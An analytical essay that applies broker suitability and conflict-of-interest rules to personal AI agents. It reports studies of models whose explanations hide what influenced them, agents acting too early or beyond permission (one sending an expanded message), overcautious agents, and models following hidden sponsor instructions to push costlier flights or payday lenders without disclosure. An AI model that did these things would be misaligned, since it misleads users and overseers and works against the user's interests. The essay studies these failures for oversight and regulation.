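The 12% is not directly comparable with the 88% for GPT-4o. The Canadian portfolios belonged to real people, who could reject advice and had circumstances that the data did not capture. The fictional clients had no circumstances beyond the facts in their profiles. Still, the two studies describe different ways of failing the customer-specific test. The Canadian advisers seem to have recommended what they themselves liked, while GPT-4o relied mostly on one of the client's answers.

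Neither problem is easy to see in a single client's file. A portfolio with 80% in stocks looks reasonable for a client who says she likes risk, and an adviser can honestly describe its advantages without mentioning that he owns the same funds. Both studies found the pattern by comparing many clients. Such comparisons matter even more for an AI model, because a widely used model could repeat the same habit with millions of people, compared with perhaps a few hundred for a human adviser.

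### When the explanation and the choice differ

Ross and Lo also compared the models' explanations with and without web search. For 100 clients per model, they had two AI models from other companies judge which explanation was better, including which was better tailored to the client. Separately, they measured how much different clients' portfolios overlapped, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

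When GPT-5.4 Nano used web search, the judges considered its explanations better tailored for 87% of the clients. But the average overlap between portfolios rose from 0.33 to 0.42, so different clients received more similar advice. The other two GPT-5.4 models also gave clients more similar portfolios when they searched. Someone reading only the explanations would have concluded that searching made Nano's advice more personal.

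More similar portfolios may be justified if the search finds a product that is good for nearly everyone. Also, the judges were AI models, and they agreed with each other only moderately. But the result shows that an explanation can become more personal while the recommendation becomes less personal, and a regulator that reads suitability reports would see only the explanation.

Other experiments have tested more directly whether models reveal what influenced them. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models chose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints with the questions to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning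 only about a quarter of the time.

Those models are now old, and both experiments used planted cues. Written reasoning can be more revealing when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, because the answer then depends on them. Recommending a portfolio probably isn't that hard for a current model. It can choose first and then write a persuasive explanation. If people reward explanations that sound good, training will not necessarily make the explanations more accurate. Human advisers can also misjudge their own motives, but a supervisor can question them about other clients and look at how they were paid.

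### Three kinds of record

Suppose the agent recommends the locked savings account and tells the woman that it pays the highest rate and that she won't need the money this year. A reviewer could look at this explanation, a log of the data and options the agent consulted, or tests that change one fact about her and rerun the agent.

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
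| The agent's explanation | What the agent told the user, including any false claims | That the stated reasons led to the choice |
| A log of data and options | Which facts and products the agent retrieved, and when | That the agent gave them any weight |
| Tests that change one fact | Whether the recommendation depends on that fact in the tested conditions | That the dependence is appropriate, or what happened in an earlier case |

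The explanation is useful even if it doesn't reveal how the agent decided. The woman can correct the assumption about when she needs the money, and a reviewer can check whether the account paid the highest rate. The explanation also commits the company to what the agent told her. If the agent promised a penalty-free withdrawal and the bank charges her $450, the company can't later say she misunderstood the risk.

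A log is best at showing what the agent did not do. If the agent never retrieved any easy-access accounts, it had no current rates for comparing them. If her calendar contained a large payment in March and the agent never opened it, the reviewer knows where the mistake began. The search times could also show whether the agent looked at alternatives before it chose a product, as the SEC's staff expect of human advisers, or only afterwards. But an agent may retrieve ten accounts and ignore nine, so the log doesn't prove that it considered them all. The company's software should create the log automatically, because a list that the model writes from memory would only be another of its explanations.

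To test whether her need for cash affects the recommendation, a reviewer could add the March payment to her profile and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends the locked account, it isn't giving that need enough weight. The reviewer should run both versions several times, because a model's advice can vary slightly for the same prompt, and a random difference might look like the effect of the added payment.

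These tests can also check an explanation. If the agent says it chose the account because she won't need the money, a profile in which she does need it should lead to a different recommendation. The reviewer can then change something the explanation does not mention, such as her sex or the order in which the accounts appear. If that changes the recommendation, the explanation left out something that influenced the choice.

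However, changing one fact at a time can make an honest explanation look false. An 80-year-old who dislikes risk and needs the money next year has several good reasons to avoid stocks. If the reviewer changes only the date the money is needed, the agent may rightly make the same recommendation because the client still dislikes risk. To see whether the date matters at all, the reviewer would also have to change it for a client who is comfortable with risk. The number of combinations grows quickly, so reviewers have to concentrate on facts that could cause serious harm if ignored.

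A test run months later may not reproduce the original decision. The company may have updated the model, interest rates will have moved, and the agent's memory will contain new information about the user. To repeat a decision, the company would have to keep the model version, the instructions and everything the agent retrieved. For a personal agent, this means storing copies of private messages, possibly for years. The company could keep these records only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. It could also test the agent on made-up clients before each update, so that whoever inspects the agent would have test results for the version the woman used, even if the company has since withdrawn it.

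## How often and how far an agent may act

A broker can have a good reason for every trade and still make too many. The quantitative suitability component of Rule 2111 therefore covers a series of recommendations taken together. An agent can make the same mistake with small purchases, bookings, messages and subscriptions. It can also go too far in a single step, for example by buying something when a reminder would have been enough.

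### When trades add up

Suppose a customer's account holds an average of $50,000 over a year. About once a week, fifty times in all, the broker recommends selling one stock and buying $7,000 of another. Each switch costs $220 in commissions and other charges. Each stock might suit the customer, but the purchases total $350,000 and the costs total $11,000.

Regulators use two ratios to judge such an account:

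turnover = yearly purchases / average account value = 350,000 / 50,000 = 7

cost-to-equity ratio = yearly costs / average account value = 11,000 / 50,000 = 22%

The broker has in effect replaced the whole account seven times. The investments must gain 22% for the customer to break even. Few portfolios gain that much in a year, and none do so reliably.

FINRA says that a turnover between three and six may make a broker liable for excessive trading, and that a turnover above six creates a presumption of excessive trading. In settlements, it has generally treated a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as a sign of excessive trading, but its guidance cites a case in which 8.7% was excessive and describes ratios above 12% as very strong evidence. The customer's profile matters too, because someone who wants to speculate can reasonably trade more than someone living on her savings. Regulators also look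 for in-and-out trading, in which a broker sells investments, buys others with the proceeds and then sells those.

One ratio can be high while the other is low. A broker who charges almost nothing per trade could reach a turnover of seven at little cost to the customer, while a few purchases of very expensive products could cost her a great deal with hardly any turnover. Both ratios leave borrowed money out of the account value. If the customer borrowed another $50,000 and the broker traded it just as often, the purchases and costs would double but her own money would not. To break even, she would then need a gain of 44% on her own money, plus enough to cover the interest.

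### Why control no longer matters

The rule against excessive trading once applied only to brokers who controlled the customer's account. A broker had actual control if authorized to trade without asking, and de facto control if the customer routinely followed the broker's advice because she could not evaluate it. In 2018, FINRA's *Quantitative Suitability* proposed dropping the control requirement to address excessive trading more effectively. FINRA removed it on 30 June 2020, the day firms had to start complying with Reg BI, which does not require control either.

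The current rule suits agents better than the old one, because many users will be able to refuse a purchase but will seldom do so. Under the old rule, a company could have argued that a user who approved every purchase controlled her own spending. A reviewer might have replied that she approved everything because she could not judge any of it, but would have had to prove this for each user. The current rule requires proof only that the broker recommended the trades and that there were too many for that customer.

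### Ratios for errands

A reviewer of a shopping agent should count the purchases that the user did not individually request, and pay particular attention to those she returned or cancelled, which most resemble in-and-out trading. Total purchases would be a poor measure because a family that spends its whole food budget every month still benefits from the food, whereas an investor whose broker replaces all the holdings in her account seven times may not benefit from the trades.

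| What adds up | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | Monthly spending on items the user did not individually request | Monthly income left after regular bills |
| Subscriptions | Monthly cost of every running subscription the agent started | Monthly income left after regular bills |
| Bookings | Fees for changes, cancellations and missed appointments | Total value of the bookings |
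| Messages | Minutes spent reading, answering and correcting the agent | Minutes the agent's work saves |

Suppose a woman has $500 a month left after her bills. In one month, her agent buys twelve small things for a total of $180, runs four subscriptions at $12 each, and incurs $22 in return and cancellation fees. No single charge exceeds $20, but the total is $250, half of her free income. If she uses only one of the subscriptions, she spends $58 that month on fees and unused subscriptions, or about 12% of her free income. The 12% is the closer equivalent of the cost-to-equity ratio.

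Subscriptions need their own row because their charges continue after the agent stops acting. An agent that starts one $10-a-month subscription every month costs its user $780 in the first year. Even if it starts no more, she pays $1,440 in the second year, when a count of new purchases would be zero.

The most obvious burden of an agent's messages is the time they take. Twelve messages a day at 30 seconds each take six minutes a day, or about 37 hours a year. If the agent saves the user 20 minutes a day, she gains 14 minutes overall, but if it saves her only four, she would be better off without it.

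But both ratios are harder to calculate for time and attention. A brokerage firm's records show the account's value and costs. No record shows how long the user would have spent on a task without the agent, or whether she would have done it at all, and the company has an interest in overestimating the time saved. Minutes also aren't interchangeable the way dollars are. Losing thirty seconds matters little to a user on a train, but may matter a lot in the middle of a difficult conversation. And a brokerage customer can see her savings shrink, while a user gets no regular report of how often her agent breaks her concentration.

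Agents also have no established threshold like the turnover rate of six or the cost-to-equity ratio of 20% used to judge brokers' trading, which took shape over decades of disputes. A reviewer could count how many messages the user acted on, but a message that her flight is on time requires no action and may still be welcome. A limit set by the user is probably more reliable, especially when the company gains from sending more messages.

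### Four levels of action

Testing how far an agent should go in a single step is easier. In October, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) published *HALO*, a test with 50 invented people. Each person had simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps, a database and text files. In 400 scenarios, events in these apps gradually revealed a need, such as a missing item for a trip, but nobody asked for help. The agent saw the events up to a certain moment, could look up more information, and then either responded once or did nothing.

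HALO sorts these responses into four levels.

| Level | What the agent does | If supplies for a trip are missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, observation | Looks things up without intervening | Checks the packing list |
| L1, attention | Points something out to the user | Reminds the user what is missing |
| L2, preparation | Prepares a step without committing the user | Drafts a payment |
| L3, execution | Changes the user's commitments or affects the outside world | Pays |

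A higher level is not necessarily better. Twenty annotators judged whether 8,000 responses from ten models were acceptable given what the agent could know at the time, with one annotator per response. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75%. GPT-OSS-20B did worst, with 30.38%.

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses. In 61.20% of these, the agent had acted too early or gone too far. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late.

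This percentage depends partly on the test's design. The researchers included moments when it was too soon to help, and the models did nothing in only about 11% of their responses, so they could rarely fail by doing too little. The balance between doing too much and doing too little could be different in everyday life.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 241 of its 800 responses, and the annotators agreed with 182 of these decisions. Qwen3.8-27B did nothing only three times and was never wrong to do so, but only 55.13% of its responses were acceptable. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at the moments both models faced. As a result, it gained 6 points in acceptable help but lost 21 points in acceptable restraint.

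But when Pei and colleagues compared two Qwen models in the same way, the one that intervened more often did better. The models in each pair differ in other respects, so neither comparison isolates the effect of how often a model intervenes.

When the timing was right, about 53% of the rejected reminders gave too little help, while 76% of the rejected executions went too far. For three quarters of these excessive executions, another model's reminder or prepared step at the same moment was acceptable.

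The level alone doesn't determine whether an agent overstepped. In one scenario, the agent had permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both responded at the highest level. Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

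Reminders were also more likely to be acceptable if the agent had first opened a relevant file or database record (59.0%, compared with 40.8% if it had not). The gap shrank to about 9 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and situations. A broker's duty of reasonable diligence is likewise based on the idea that research leads to better recommendations.

HALO does not test how often an agent should act. It judges each moment separately, with no record of the agent's earlier interventions. In daily use, an agent that did as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash and made ten such decisions a day would get nearly three of them wrong.

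### What people put up with

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduced Proactivity-Gym, which tests agents over a week or more of simulated life. The researchers also gave 30 students and professionals, nearly all of whom had used AI agents, scenarios mostly adapted from Proactivity-Gym and asked them to imagine being the user.

In some of these scenarios, the user had told the agent to ask before acting. Participants chose between an agent that did complete work without asking and one that asked but left out a detail, such as the meaning of one phrase in a set of language notes. They chose the agent that asked in 68.3% of comparisons. In other scenarios, the user had told the agent to go ahead. One agent went ahead but left something out, while the other did complete work but asked for unnecessary approval. Participants chose the agent that followed the instruction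 only 15.0% of the time.

Participants tolerated needless questions for the sake of complete work in 85% of comparisons, but tolerated unauthorised action in only about 32%. Each figure comes from about 60 comparisons by people who know the technology well. The overcautious agent had already done the work and needed only approval, so the result doesn't show that people would tolerate an agent that stayed silent.

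Participants also rated their trust in an agent over an imaginary week. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about when to ask for approval, and rose by 1.27 when an agent began respecting them again. The task results were correct throughout. One participant wrote, "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested." These averages include agents that asked when they should have gone ahead, so too much caution also lowers trust.

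Participants' willingness to accept help depended heavily on its timing. They would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing in only 26.7% of cases, but they would accept work done overnight in 97.8% of cases, even if they had to correct it in the morning. When immediate help required just ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline, 64.4% still preferred to wait. An agent could therefore be much less of a burden, without doing less work, by saving up its less urgent messages.

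Current models often misjudge how much independence a user wants them to have. Oh and colleagues tested nine models in 23 configurations. Claude Opus 5 chose the level of independence the simulated user wanted in 52.4% of cases, and the other models did so in 39% to 51%. The models were reluctant to act alone, which is partly why they did worse with users who preferred to delegate. In HALO, the most common fault was acting too early, but most of the responses were only reminders. The two results are compatible because a model can speak up too soon and still hesitate to finish a job the user has handed over.

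### Approval before a purchase

The simplest way to keep an agent from going too far is to make it ask the user first. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase an agent makes. The user adds a card once. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) explains that before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code. The system also records what she allowed the agent to buy.

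This prevents an agent from spending money because it misread an email or assumed without basis that the user wanted to buy something. It can also stop a purchase if the total is higher than the user expected. A malicious website can't trick the agent into revealing a real card number, because the agent doesn't have one. The record helps settle later disputes about what the user authorised.

However, the user sees only the current purchase, not whether the agent overlooked a cheaper seller or that this is the twelfth small purchase of the month. The woman who lost half of her free income could have approved every charge. A broker could not rely on such approvals, because a customer's agreement does not make a recommendation suitable.

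Frequent approval requests may also make users less careful. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an opinion piece from a design company, argues that people who see the same prompt repeatedly start approving it without reading. It offers no measurements of agents, but a similar problem has been measured in medicine. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but a habit of dismissing alerts makes it easier to miss an important one.

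Asking less often could therefore protect the user better. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a month, of which four are mistakes, one costing $300 and three costing $10 each. If it asks about all 100 and the user reads one request in five, she prevents $66 of losses on average. If it asks only about the ten purchases above $100 and she reads nine in ten, she prevents $270 on average. The figures are invented, and the result depends on how quickly people stop reading. A company could measure that by occasionally putting an obvious error in a test prompt.

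AI Guild Blue would have the agent ask for approval only when an action is both high-stakes and irreversible. The agent could carry out reversible actions and then offer to undo them or list them in a digest, and it could follow a fixed rule for minor irreversible ones. But small purchases could then add up without the user noticing, so the agent also needs a limit on their total.

*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported plans for spending caps and restrictions on merchants. An agent with such advance approval would have what securities law calls actual control, and a spending cap would be the first safeguard here that applies to a series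 of purchases.

A cap still falls short of quantitative suitability, which requires a reason to believe that the total spending makes sense for the particular user. An agent with a $300 monthly limit could spend $299 every month on things its user hardly wants without breaking the rule. A monthly statement would help her judge whether the total makes sense, particularly if it listed what she had returned or never used. Subscriptions could also end after three months unless she renewed them.

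### The cost of doing too little

All of these safeguards make an agent more cautious, and caution can also do harm. Suppose a man has a trip in six weeks and an expired passport. If an agent notices and says nothing, he may miss the trip, while an unnecessary reminder would take ten seconds of his time. HALO would count either mistake as one unacceptable response. A reviewer should weigh mistakes by the harm they do. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by avoiding many trivial interruptions, even if its silence led to a few disasters.

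If an agent weighs each reminder separately, as in the earlier choice between acting, asking and waiting, sending nearly every one will seem worthwhile. But each extra message makes the user a little less likely to read the others. He may miss the passport reminder if it arrives among thirty notices about discounts and parcel deliveries. The agent therefore has to count the risk that a trivial message will hide an important one, and leave some messages unsent.

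Quantitative suitability doesn't address inactivity, but US regulators have dealt with a form of it called "reverse churning". A customer who rarely trades is better off paying per trade. If a broker moves her into an account that charges 1% a year and then does almost nothing, she pays for service she doesn't receive. An agent that charges a monthly fee could fail its user in the same way. The user may not notice, because she can't tell whether the agent missed a refund deadline or found nothing to do.

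A reviewer could look for such failures by sampling the user's records afterwards and listing the deadlines, refunds and price rises that the agent could have seen. The review would show how many of these the agent missed, and how many unwanted messages and purchases the user received over the same period.

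## Payments and product steering

A payment can change which product an agent recommends. Suppose the bank offering the locked savings account pays the agent's deployer $50 for each new customer. The deployer then gains from the recommendation even if the woman would be better off with easy access to her money. Financial regulators require firms to disclose, reduce or remove such conflicts of interest.

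### Disclose, reduce or remove

Under the SEC's definition in Reg BI, a conflict of interest can influence a broker "consciously or unconsciously", so an honest broker can have one. The firm's duties depend on the arrangement that creates the conflict.

| Arrangement | What Reg BI requires of the firm |
| --- | --- |
| A prize for the broker who sells the most of one fund this month | Remove it |
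| A higher commission for the broker on the firm's own funds, all year round | Disclose it and reduce its effect on the broker |
| A bonus for total sales | Disclose it and reduce its effect on the broker |
| A menu that contains only the firm's own products | Disclose the limit and keep it from putting the firm's interest first |
| A payment from a fund company that stays with the firm | At least disclose it |

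Reg BI bans time-limited contests and bonuses for selling specific securities because, the SEC explains, they create high-pressure situations for brokers. Without the time limit, a firm may reward brokers for selling its own products, as long as it addresses the conflict of interest.

To reduce a conflict, a firm often has to change how it pays its brokers. Suppose a broker keeps 30% of her commissions for the year, or 40% of all of them if they total at least $500,000. At $499,000 she has earned $149,700. One more sale with a $1,000 commission raises her pay to $200,000, so that sale is worth $50,300 to her. The SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022), another staff bulletin, suggests avoiding thresholds of this kind, capping what a broker can earn across comparable products, and watching recommendations made near a threshold.

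Disclosure alone does not satisfy the duty. The staff say a firm that has a conflict should state that it has one, rather than that it "may" have one, and explain who pays, how much, and how the payment could affect the advice. If a conflict is too complicated for an investment adviser's client to give informed consent, the staff expect the adviser to reduce or remove it.

These rules fit an AI agent awkwardly. Reg BI's requirement to reduce conflicts covers incentives for "a natural person", and an agent has no pay to adjust. If a brokerage replaced its brokers with an agent and instructed it to prefer the firm's own funds, the firm would still have to disclose the preference and could not put its own interest first, but the detailed guidance on commissions and thresholds would not apply. A reviewer should treat the instruction as equivalent to a broker's bonus. Banning only time-limited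 sales contests also makes little sense for software, because deadlines don't pressure it and a permanent instruction could do more harm than a temporary one.

### What commissions do to human advice

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors posing as customers on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some auditors described a portfolio that chased recent returns, an error that benefits advisers who earn money from trading. Others described a large holding in their employer's stock, or a well-diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, which leaves an adviser little to sell.

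The advisers in the study did not correct customers' errors and often encouraged those that earned the advisers money. They pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the customer already had a good, cheap portfolio. They recommended active funds in about half of the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten. Washington Monthly's *think twice about that financial advisor* (2012) called the study important "if cosmically unsurprising", because the right products for most people pay little commission.

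The audit shows the direction of the bias in the advice, but not whether a stricter duty would have reduced it. Two studies of annuity sales come closer to answering that question. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang (2020) examined variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments they hold. Insurers usually paid brokers more for selling the worse ones, and sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interest as to the customer's. When the Department of Labor moved in 2016 to make brokers fiduciaries for retirement savings, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. Some of this drop may have had other causes, and insurers also began offering more low-cost products.

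Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi (2019) compared annuity sales on either side of borders between US states whose courts treat brokers as fiduciaries and states whose courts do not. Fiduciary duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year. Over twenty years, $100,000 earning 5.25% a year rather than 5% grows by about $13,000 more. The researchers concluded that the duty mainly limited bad advice, rather than merely raising costs and driving some firms out.

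Annuities are complicated and pay high commissions, so a stricter duty probably has more to correct in annuity sales than in sales of simple savings accounts. Still, both studies suggest that a duty can change what people sell even when their customers cannot judge the product.

### When disclosure made advice worse

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for a company, but it can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance and receiving advice from someone who had examined it closely.

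Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the experimenters didn't tell the guessers about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18.10, compared with about $16.80 for guessers who weren't told, and they earned less money.

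The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, or because disclosing the conflict made exaggeration feel fair. They couldn't refuse the conflict in that experiment. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose, many turned down the conflicted arrangement if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more to deter a company from taking a seller's money than to help a user who reads about it afterwards.

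After a warning, the user of a language model could still discount the advice too little, even though the model has no feeling that the warning frees it to exaggerate. The user also has less to go on than the coin guessers, who could at least see the jar. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and can get advice elsewhere.

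### Advisers who make the same mistakes themselves

Payments cannot explain all bad advice. In 2021, Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero published a study of how more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 of their clients invested. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive active funds with their own money, just as their clients did. Many continued after leaving the industry, so they were not doing it to impress clients.

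If these advisers had lost their commissions, they would probably have kept giving much the same advice, because they believed it. Commissions may still have had an influence earlier, because firms that profit from active funds hire and train advisers, and people who believe in the product are likely to stay longer.

Language models can also give poor advice when no sponsor pays to influence it. Ross and Lo's tests involved no sponsor, yet GPT-4o based its stock recommendations almost entirely on one answer about risk. A reviewer who removed every payment would still have to check whether the agent understood the product and the customer.

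### A sponsored flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a company gives a model a reason to favour a product. In the study, 23 models acted as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions, which the company writes and the customer does not see, suggested, but did not insist, that the model prioritise certain airlines that paid the site a commission. Each model then had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

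Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to customers who seemed poor (49%).

In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline and asked the model to book a flight with it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the customer and on whether the model reasoned first. The models stated no false prices, flight times or stops. But when they mentioned the sponsored flight, on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the price 21% of the time.

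A check for false statements would have passed these replies. The missing disclosures are fairly easy to fix, because the company's software can attach a label to every sponsored offer without relying on the model. The choice of flight is harder. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

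The most troubling test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A person in financial trouble asked for advice, and hidden instructions told the model to promote certain lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so the result also depends on the model.

The flights differed mainly in price, so the right answer was unusually clear. In real shopping, a sponsored product often has some advantage, so it is harder to tell a biased recommendation from a debatable one. Companies have since replaced most of the tested models.

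### Lower commissions did not help

Wu and colleagues also measured what the models were responding to. They described the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. The constant α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. β measures how strongly the extra cost to the customer, relative to the customer's wealth, affects the recommendation, and γ measures the effect of the company's commission. For most models, the general tendency was strong and the customer's cost had some effect. The commission had a weaker and less consistent effect.

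*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% had almost no effect, but the customer's wealth had a very large one, even though a person with $200,000 has no more reason than anyone else to pay double for a comparable flight.

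Regulators try to reduce human brokers' conflicts of interest by evening out the pay for similar products. With a model like this one, cutting the commission from 20% to 1% would not change the advice if the instruction to favour sponsored airlines stayed in place. The size of the commission still matters to the company, which decides whether to write such an instruction, but a reviewer can't assume that a small commission means a small bias.

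### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues ran the four main experiments on twelve models, ten with open weights and two from OpenAI. The models recommended the sponsored flight about as often as those in the original study. The researchers then tested four versions of a short request added to the customer's message.

| Added request | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
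| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request nearly eliminated the bias, but it combined the table with a rule about price for the model to follow. The rule worked almost as well without the table, and nobody tested the table without the rule. A clear criterion from the customer probably leaves a model less room to favour a sponsor. Asking for an independent adviser provides no criterion, which may be why that request did worst.

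With GPT-4o, the customer's request also lowered the rate more than an instruction from the company did. The rate fell from 45% to 26% when the hidden instructions told the model to serve only the customer, and to zero when the customer asked for the table and the cheapest flight.

Stating criteria in a request helps users who know what to type. But a proactive agent may act before its user has typed anything, so the request would have to be a standing one, and "cheapest acceptable" is a poor rule for choosing a doctor or a mattress. The company could instead have the agent write down the relevant criteria before it sees which sellers pay.

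Payday lenders appeared in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. These counts came from a search for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so they included replies that warned against payday loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies by hand and judged that such errors were rare. They argue that asking for a comparison would not protect someone in financial distress, but they tested such requests only on flights. A table comparing the yearly cost of a payday loan with that of a credit union loan might help some borrowers who thought to ask for it.

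Small choices in the test greatly affected its results. Three AI judges read the same 1,000 replies about flights and put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early version, one judge had too little room to finish its reasoning and returned no verdicts, which produced a rate of 4.7%. A company that publishes a reassuring figure for its own agent should therefore also publish the test.

### When the shop does the steering

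Even an agent with no sponsors of its own has to shop on sites with sponsored products. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in simulated shops that place the platform's preferred products near the top of the search results, labeled "sponsored". An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the flight study, bought the best product every time without these placements and 63.3% of the time with them. When the researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60 attempts.

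The agent's deployer gains nothing from such a mistake, so a rule about conflicts of interest would not cover it. The mistake is a failure of care, like that of a broker who repeats a fund company's brochure. The agent could have read past the first few results, and the ones it should have doubted were labeled.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses this kind of influence in money. Suppose two kettles are identical except that one has a badge. The researchers raise the price of the badged kettle until the agent chooses it only half the time. If that happens at $115 while the plain one costs $100, the badge is worth $15 to the seller. Counting choices at equal prices would not reveal this amount, because an agent might always choose the badged kettle whether the badge was worth fifty cents or $30. The researchers ran 113,472 trials with seven models. A reviewer could use the same method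 to measure how much more a user would pay because of the deployer's instruction.

### Asking only about the paid product's strengths

A company can steer a recommendation without changing how products are ranked. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) separated a shopping assistant into two parts. One part asks the customer a question, and the other recommends a product based on the answer and the product data, without being told which product is sponsored.

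In one of Li's examples, a customer is choosing between two pairs of headphones. Li does not name the first feature, so it is called sound quality here.

| Headphones | Sound quality | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | $103 |
| B (sponsored) | 4 | 10 | 6 | $114 |

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Battery life is the same for both products, and this harmless-sounding question leaves out sound quality, where B is much worse.

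Suppose one customer gives sound quality a weight of 68%, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. Another gives sound quality 22%, comfort 68% and battery life 10%. Both truthfully answer that comfort matters more than battery life. Li scores each product by multiplying the weights by the scores, dividing by 10 and subtracting 1/400 for every extra dollar of price:

B for the first customer: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11/400 ≈ 0.52

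A for the first customer: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.76

For the second customer, B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.53. Both customers give the recommender the same answer, so it recommends B to both. B is a good choice for the second customer but a bad one for the first.

Checking the final ranking would not reveal the problem, because the recommender followed the evidence it was given, which included nothing about the sponsor. Li had an AI judge read 20 conversations in which the assistant had asked slanted questions. The judge found the recommendation consistent with the customer's answer in all 20, although five customers received a clearly worse product. When it assessed whether the question covered the important trade-off, it marked all 20 as failures.

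Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a slanted one. The slanted questions left 12 simulated customers worse off and none better off. A second recommender, from another company, made the same choices when given the same questions and answers.

However, Li had explicitly told the assistant to leave out the rival's main strength. When the instructions only mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product and asked the assistant to stay helpful, the sponsored product won 40% of the time, the same rate as with neutral questions. The experiment shows that a company could steer customers this way, and that reviewers would have to look at the questions to notice. It used invented customers and very simple products, so it doesn't show that any real company does this or that a model would do it unprompted.

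Li tried a safeguard that calculates the most a customer could lose given what she has said, and asks a further neutral question if that loss is too high. This works, but after slanted questions it needed the second question in 60% of cases and did no better than asking a neutral question at the start. An easier check would be to rerun the assistant with a different sponsor. If its question changes, the payment has influenced what it asks.

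The duty to know the customer helps here in a way that a conflict rule aimed at recommendations does not. Whatever the reason, a broker who asks only about comfort has not made a reasonable effort to learn what the customer needs.

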